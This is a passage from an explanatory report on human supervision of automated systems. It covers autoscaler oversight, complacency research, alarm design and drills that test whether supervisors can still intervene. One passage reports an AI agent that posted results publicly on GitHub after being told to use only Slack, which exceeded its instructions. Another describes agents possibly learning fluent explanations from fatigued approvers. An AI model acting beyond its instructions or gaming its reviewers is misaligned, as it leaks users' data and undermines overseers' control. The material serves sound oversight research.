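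The formula assumes that the systems are independent, that the times are fairly constant, and that the interaction time includes the effort of remembering what each system was doing. Its most important assumption is that requests do not coincide. Ten autoscalers that each need one minute of attention in every ten would fill the engineer's whole shift, and the schedule would work only if no two needed attention at the same time.

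In practice, requests can overlap. If each of the ten autoscalers needs attention at a random time, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. With five autoscalers, this falls to about 8 per cent. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who studied several operators supervising robots together, found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

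A shared fault is worse for a supervisor than unrelated faults because it affects many systems at once. Suppose ten news sites use the same database provider, and a fault there makes all ten autoscalers add servers at the same moment. The engineer has two minutes to cancel and needs one minute for each site, so eight of the ten harmful changes go ahead. The average workload on calm days would not have revealed this risk. The owners should limit the number of systems per supervisor based on how many could need help in the same two minutes, or give the engineer one button that pauses them all.

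### Withdrawing autonomy and restoring it

The owners should be quicker to restore human intervention than to remove it. Extending autonomy takes months of evidence, but one harmful change may justify suspending it while someone finds the cause. The survey respondent who wrote "fully-automated till first incident" presumably meant something like this.

A suspension need not apply to everything or last long. An autoscaler with a harm rate of one per cent would still make about two harmful changes a year, and sending it back to giving advice each time would waste most of the benefit of automation. The cause should determine how far back it goes:

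- If readings leave the range that the record covers, the engineer approves changes in the new conditions, and the autoscaler continues as before in the old ones.
- If the owners find the cause of a harmful change and can exclude it with a limit, they add the limit, test it and restore the previous step.
- If nobody can explain a harmful change, the engineer approves every change until someone can.
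- If the owners replace the planner, the new one starts by recommending only.

None of this helps if nobody notices the harm. Suppose the harm rate on the news site rises to 5 per cent, or ten harmful changes a year, none of them obvious enough to trigger an alarm. If the engineer reviews one change in ten and recognises 80 per cent of the harmful ones in that sample, there is a 43 per cent chance of finding none in a whole year. Reviewing changes afterwards doesn't delay or block them, so with only 200 changes a year the engineer might as well read every report the next morning. Sampling makes more sense for a system that makes thousands of changes a week.

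OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case of withdrawal and return. The system was a general-purpose AI agent built to work alone for long periods, not a managing system with a MAPE-K loop, but the company faced similar decisions about oversight. OpenAI had given a limited group of its staff access to the model and was monitoring its use when the model did things that the company's tests had not anticipated. For example, it was told to post some results only to Slack, but it followed a benchmark's instructions and posted them publicly on GitHub.

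OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run, because a series of actions can have an unacceptable result even when each one looks harmless. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether it continues.

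Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access with deliberately cautious safeguards, which it has since adjusted to reduce unnecessary interruptions. In July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

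The order of events is sensible, but the evidence for the return is limited. OpenAI assessed its own safeguards and gave no counts. The replay used the kinds of failure that had prompted the new safeguards, so it was a weak test of how they would handle a new kind. The company also notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original behaviour. The record is also short, at several weeks. This evidence might justify limited access under continued monitoring, but not much more.

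Monitoring whole runs is useful for simpler systems too. An autoscaler with permission to add 13 servers at a time could do so three times in ten minutes and overload the database, even though each change is within its limit. The hourly cap in the table of steps is meant to prevent this.

Restoring intervention also requires enough people to do it. Suppose one engineer supervises 30 autoscalers that each need one minute of attention every 30 minutes. A faulty update to their shared planner then returns them all to an earlier step, where each needs one minute every ten minutes. The work now takes three engineers, even if the requests never coincide. If the owners have only one, they need to decide beforehand which autoscalers will stop adapting until someone is free.

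## Checking that the supervisor can still intervene

Owners who have enough supervisors on duty also need to know that those people would notice a harmful change and stop it in time. Supervisors become less likely to do so as the system improves, because they get less practice. The news site's autoscaler proposes two harmful changes a year and 198 that need no action, so its engineer gets only two chances a year to practise stopping one. If a better version proposed one harmful change every five years, an engineer could do the job for years without stopping any.

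### Ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, based mainly on industrial process plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but leaves them the tasks the designer could not automate. The operators end up watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that come from doing the work. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. These skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a novice when taking over a plant that is already behaving abnormally. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators,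 whose successors would never acquire the same skills. The news site could face the same problem when the engineers who once added servers by hand leave.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to build this picture, while the news site's engineer has two minutes to do so.

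Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of an airliner that crashed at Detroit in 1987. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly for take-off, the warning system they relied on did not work, and only one person on board survived.

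Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a failing engine until it no longer could, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An autoscaler that kept adding servers to offset a slowly worsening software fault would hide the fault by keeping the page times normal.

Bainbridge's most radical objection is that supervision may be impossible in principle. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster than a person and can take more into account, no person can check those decisions as they happen. This is a strong argument against having an engineer recalculate whether the site needs 23 servers, but a weaker one against having the engineer check the database, because the autoscaler has no data about it.

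### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and say it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. An engineer who stops opening the autoscaler's notices is misusing it, while one who cancels 40 good changes to be safe is underusing it.

Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on people's performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation. The owners of the news site would do this if they installed the autoscaler and told an engineer with a full workload to monitor it as well. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an assessor who finds either should examine how the job was designed before blaming the engineer.

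### Experiments on people who supervise automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for system malfunctions. The software detected a constant share of the malfunctions in one condition, and a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes in the other. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the software's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated.

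*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report by the same group, describes what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults each completed twelve ten-minute blocks. Every block contained 16 malfunctions, shown by a pointer moving away from the middle of its gauge. At high reliability the software corrected 14 and left two for the participant, and at low reliability it corrected nine and left seven. The participant had ten seconds to notice each one and press the right key.

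The two groups performed about equally in the first block. People whose software varied soon caught over 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a total failure. The constant group then improved but still did not match the other group.

Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 14 malfunctions or nine. People seem to have become complacent because the software's performance never changed, not because it was especially good. But even the better version missed one malfunction in eight, so the experiment does not show how people would behave with an autoscaler that is right 99 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that complacency could still limit performance at that level.

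A supervisor's other work also affects whether they notice failures. In the 1993 study, people whose only task was to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) likewise conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. An on-call engineer is usually in this position, because they are probably fixing something else when the notice arrives.

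To intervene in time, a supervisor must notice a failure and then quickly decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task that was partly or fully automated by an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening, took longer to make decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving information. If so, an engineer who reads every notice may still be slow to respond when the autoscaler fails.

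Full manual control is also a poor solution. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached its centre, at ten levels of automation. The students let the most boxes through under full manual control. They eliminated more when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, but fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy.

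Later researchers describe a similar trade-off with the "lumberjack analogy", in which a taller tree falls harder. More automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails.

### People who supervise AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They argue that using agents wears down the attention and skill needed to oversee them. The user often wants to finish a task but is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Users who keep approving requests may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

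Their position paper has no experiment of its own but draws on recent studies. In a study by Dhanorkar and others, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became mentally distant from the code they had to review. Similarly, Anthropic found that its users approved nearly all permission requests, and Wu and colleagues found that more permissive developers more often approved actions without close review.

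Some of the other evidence is less direct. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, a task quite different from supervising an agent. Self-reports and observed shortcuts are reasons for concern, but they don't measure what share of harmful actions the supervisor would stop, which an owner needs to know.

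Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. In the flight simulation, the constant group was still missing failures after 100 minutes, which gives some reason to doubt that people adapt on their own. But people who work with an agent for a year have much more time to learn, and finding out which of their approvals were mistakes would help them.

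Poor supervision could also affect the system itself. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, a tired user who accepts any fluent explanation teaches the agent to produce fluent explanations. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop but have not measured it. Owners whose planner learns from approvals should check some of them against what happened afterwards.

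### When supervision is worse than none

In the invented supervision example, explanations helped the supervisor catch 80 per cent of harmful changes. If complacency reduces this to 30 per cent and the other figures stay the same, the expected loss per change rises from 3 + 19q to 3 + 69q.

| Harm rate (q) | No supervision | Supervisor catches 80% | Supervisor catches 30% | Catch rate needed to break even |
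|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 4.90 | 9.90 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3.95 | 6.45 | 59% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 3.76 | 5.76 | 74% |
| 0.03 | 3 | 3.57 | 5.07 | 99% |

At a harm rate of 0.05, supervision was worthwhile with an attentive engineer. With a complacent one, the system lost 6.45 points per change, compared with 5 without supervision, because supervision still delayed changes and wrongly blocked some of them but prevented too little harm to make up for it.

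The last column shows why this is hard to avoid. As the system improves, it makes fewer harmful changes, so a supervisor has to catch a larger share of them to be worth having. But the supervisor is likely to catch a smaller share, because there are fewer to learn from. An owner who measured the catch rate only when the system was new could easily keep paying for supervision long after it stopped being useful.

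Complacency also weakens the evidence for reducing supervision. After 100 independent changes with no recognised harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is just under 4 per cent with the attentive engineer but 10 per cent with the complacent one. The record is the same in both cases, so the owners might give the autoscaler more independence because the engineer was not checking its changes closely.

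### How many alerts one person can check

Alarms can direct the engineer's attention to the adaptations that need it, but even a good alarm may produce too many alerts. Suppose a service makes 10,000 adaptations a day and 0.1 per cent of them are harmful. Its alarm catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones.

| | Adaptations per day | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
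| Harmful | 10 | 9.9 |
| Good | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 110 |

Only 9 per cent of the alerts are true, even though the alarm classifies 99 per cent of the adaptations correctly. Good adaptations are so common that the 1 per cent wrongly flagged far outnumber all the harmful ones. Parasuraman and Riley describe such false alarms as a frequent cause of disuse, because designers often choose an alarm's settings without considering how rare the condition is.

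At five minutes each, the alerts take about nine hours, longer than one engineer's working day. Even with someone on duty around the clock, if alerts came at random times, about 38 per cent would arrive while that person was still busy with an earlier one. An average workload, like the one in the fan-out calculation, would not show these delays.

A less sensitive alarm may therefore protect the service better. Suppose it catches only 90 per cent of harmful adaptations but wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of good ones. The engineer then gets about 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them true, and can check them all in about 95 minutes.

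If the engineer has four hours a day for this work, they can examine only 48 of the original alarm's 110 alerts. Choosing those at random, they would examine about four of the ten harmful adaptations, compared with nine under the stricter alarm. The owners would still need another safeguard for the one that the stricter alarm misses each day.

A second automatic check could also reduce false alerts without discarding many true ones, but only if it uses different information. A program that reads the same traffic figures would probably make the same mistakes.

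### Four checks of a supervisor's ability to intervene

An organisation chart cannot show whether supervision works, so an assessor has to test it. The figures below are examples for the news site.

| Check | How to run it | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | Mix notices of known harmful changes with the real ones | Engineers catch 9 out of 30 |
| Timed takeover drills | Simulate a fault without warning during normal work, and time the response until the site is stable | In a quarter of drills, the engineer acts after the two minutes are over |
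| Veto and override rates | Compare them over time, along with how long engineers spend on each notice | Engineers spend a few seconds on every notice, however large the change |
| Stop function | Use it on a busy copy of the site while servers are booting | The autoscaler starts the same change again 30 seconds later |

Seeded faults give the most direct estimate of the catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output, and suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. On the news site, the test software should display the planned change without carrying it out, so that a mistake does no damage.

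The test needs enough faults to show whether supervision is worthwhile. If engineers catch 24 out of 30, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 63 to 91 per cent, which is above the 59 per cent needed at a harm rate of 0.05. If they catch eight out of ten, the rate is the same but the interval is about 49 to 94 per cent, which includes 59 per cent, so the owners could not tell.

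Seeding works less well on a system with few real faults. Thirty seeded faults a year would far outnumber the news site's two real ones, and the engineer would probably be more alert than usual. Bainbridge also warned that artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators attentive would make them stop trusting the system. The assessor can reduce both problems by using fewer faults over a longer period, telling engineers afterwards which ones were tests, and leaving the tests out of the autoscaler's own record. A service with ten real faults a day could add one more without much effect.

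The faults should include a missing alarm and a wrong diagnosis, since people may handle one well and the other badly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced alarms that failed to sound, while others were only told that this might happen. Experiencing these failures made people less complacent about the alarms, and they missed fewer faults, but it didn't make them less complacent about the diagnoses or less likely to act on wrong ones.

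Takeover drills test whether the engineer can act in time after noticing a problem. The drills should include nights, new staff and engineers busy with other work. Some should also remove the usual dashboard because, as Bainbridge pointed out, operators who are used to computer displays may lose them in an emergency. If engineers notice 80 per cent of harmful changes but act in time on three-quarters of those, they prevent only 60 per cent. Testing only one of these abilities would make the supervision look much better than it is.

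Veto rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. An engineer who catches 80 per cent of harmful changes and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of good ones would cancel about 11.5 of the site's 200 changes a year. If the catch rate fell to 30 per cent, the engineer would still cancel about 10.5, and nobody would notice the difference. A long period with no vetoes is more suspicious, but it could mean that the autoscaler has improved rather than that the engineer has stopped intervening. Seeded faults can show which explanation is right.

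The time spent on each notice can give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. An engineer whose manager counts vetoes can easily veto more often. Using the results to improve the notices and training is therefore safer than using them to rank staff.

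Overrides can also reveal a fault in the system. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026), Jerry, Moreno and Martínez propose that human-on-the-loop supervisors track the number of alerts, how often the software requests human review, and whether reviewers repeatedly override the same kind of output. These patterns can show that performance is drifting, even if no single case is alarming. The proposed design has not yet been tested in a user study.

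The stop function needs its own test because the button may cancel a change without stopping the loop. If the engineer cancels the 13 servers during a database fault, the autoscaler will read the same 1,800 requests per second half a minute later and plan the same change. The engineer then has to keep cancelling while trying to repair the database. A "stop" button of the kind Article 14 describes should also block new changes until a person restores the loop. The assessor should check what happens to half-started servers, whether the button works when the network is overloaded, and whether every engineer on the rota has permission to use it.

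### Keeping supervisors able to act

One remedy is adaptive task allocation, in which the system periodically gives some work back to people. Parasuraman and colleagues reported testing this in 1992 with another 24 young adults. Most of them did three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one to the software for ten minutes, and then took it back. They repeated this sequence four times. Automating one task sometimes improved performance on the others, although practice reduced this benefit. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control.

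This is encouraging for short handovers, but ten minutes away from a task is very different from six months. The participants also supervised the automated task rather poorly. Afterwards they reported noticing 50 per cent of the errors deliberately introduced in tracking, 40 per cent in monitoring and 25 per cent in fuel management. The researchers did not question them after every block, to avoid prompting them to look for errors. Handing work back may keep people in practice, but it does not ensure that they watch closely while the software has control.

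Rotation reduces fatigue by giving supervisors a break from watching. Its main drawback is the time each new supervisor needs to understand the situation. If supervisors change every 30 minutes and each arrives 15 minutes early, an hour of supervision takes an hour and a half of staff time. Rotation also gives each supervisor less experience of harmful changes. With six engineers sharing the news site's two harmful changes a year, each would see one about every three years, so rotation needs to be combined with practice. A site with a dependable alarm may be better off with an on-call engineer than with someone watching a screen.

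Planned manual work deals with skill loss more directly. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or providing simulator practice where that would be absurd. Suppose the news site's engineers handle 20 surges a year by hand and take a minute longer than the autoscaler each time. If each surge exceeds the servers' capacity by 800 requests per second, this would delay or lose 960,000 requests a year. An outage would lose as many in about nine minutes, so the practice is worthwhile if it reduces total outage time by more than that each year. Practising on a copy of the site would provide similar benefits without inconveniencing readers, but the copy has to be built and maintained.

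Practice on familiar faults also has limits because, as Bainbridge observed, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The engineer might, for example, practise telling a real surge from readers' repeated requests, with a different cause each time. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. Owners who expect automation to save money may not have budgeted for this training.

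If engineers still catch only 30 per cent of seeded faults after better notices and more practice, the owners should stop counting the engineers as a safeguard. At a harm rate of 0.05, removing the engineer would reduce the expected loss from 6.45 points to 5, but automatically blocking large changes while the database is slow might reduce it much further. Bainbridge argued that failures too fast for any person require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that can't be provided and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, the process should not be built.
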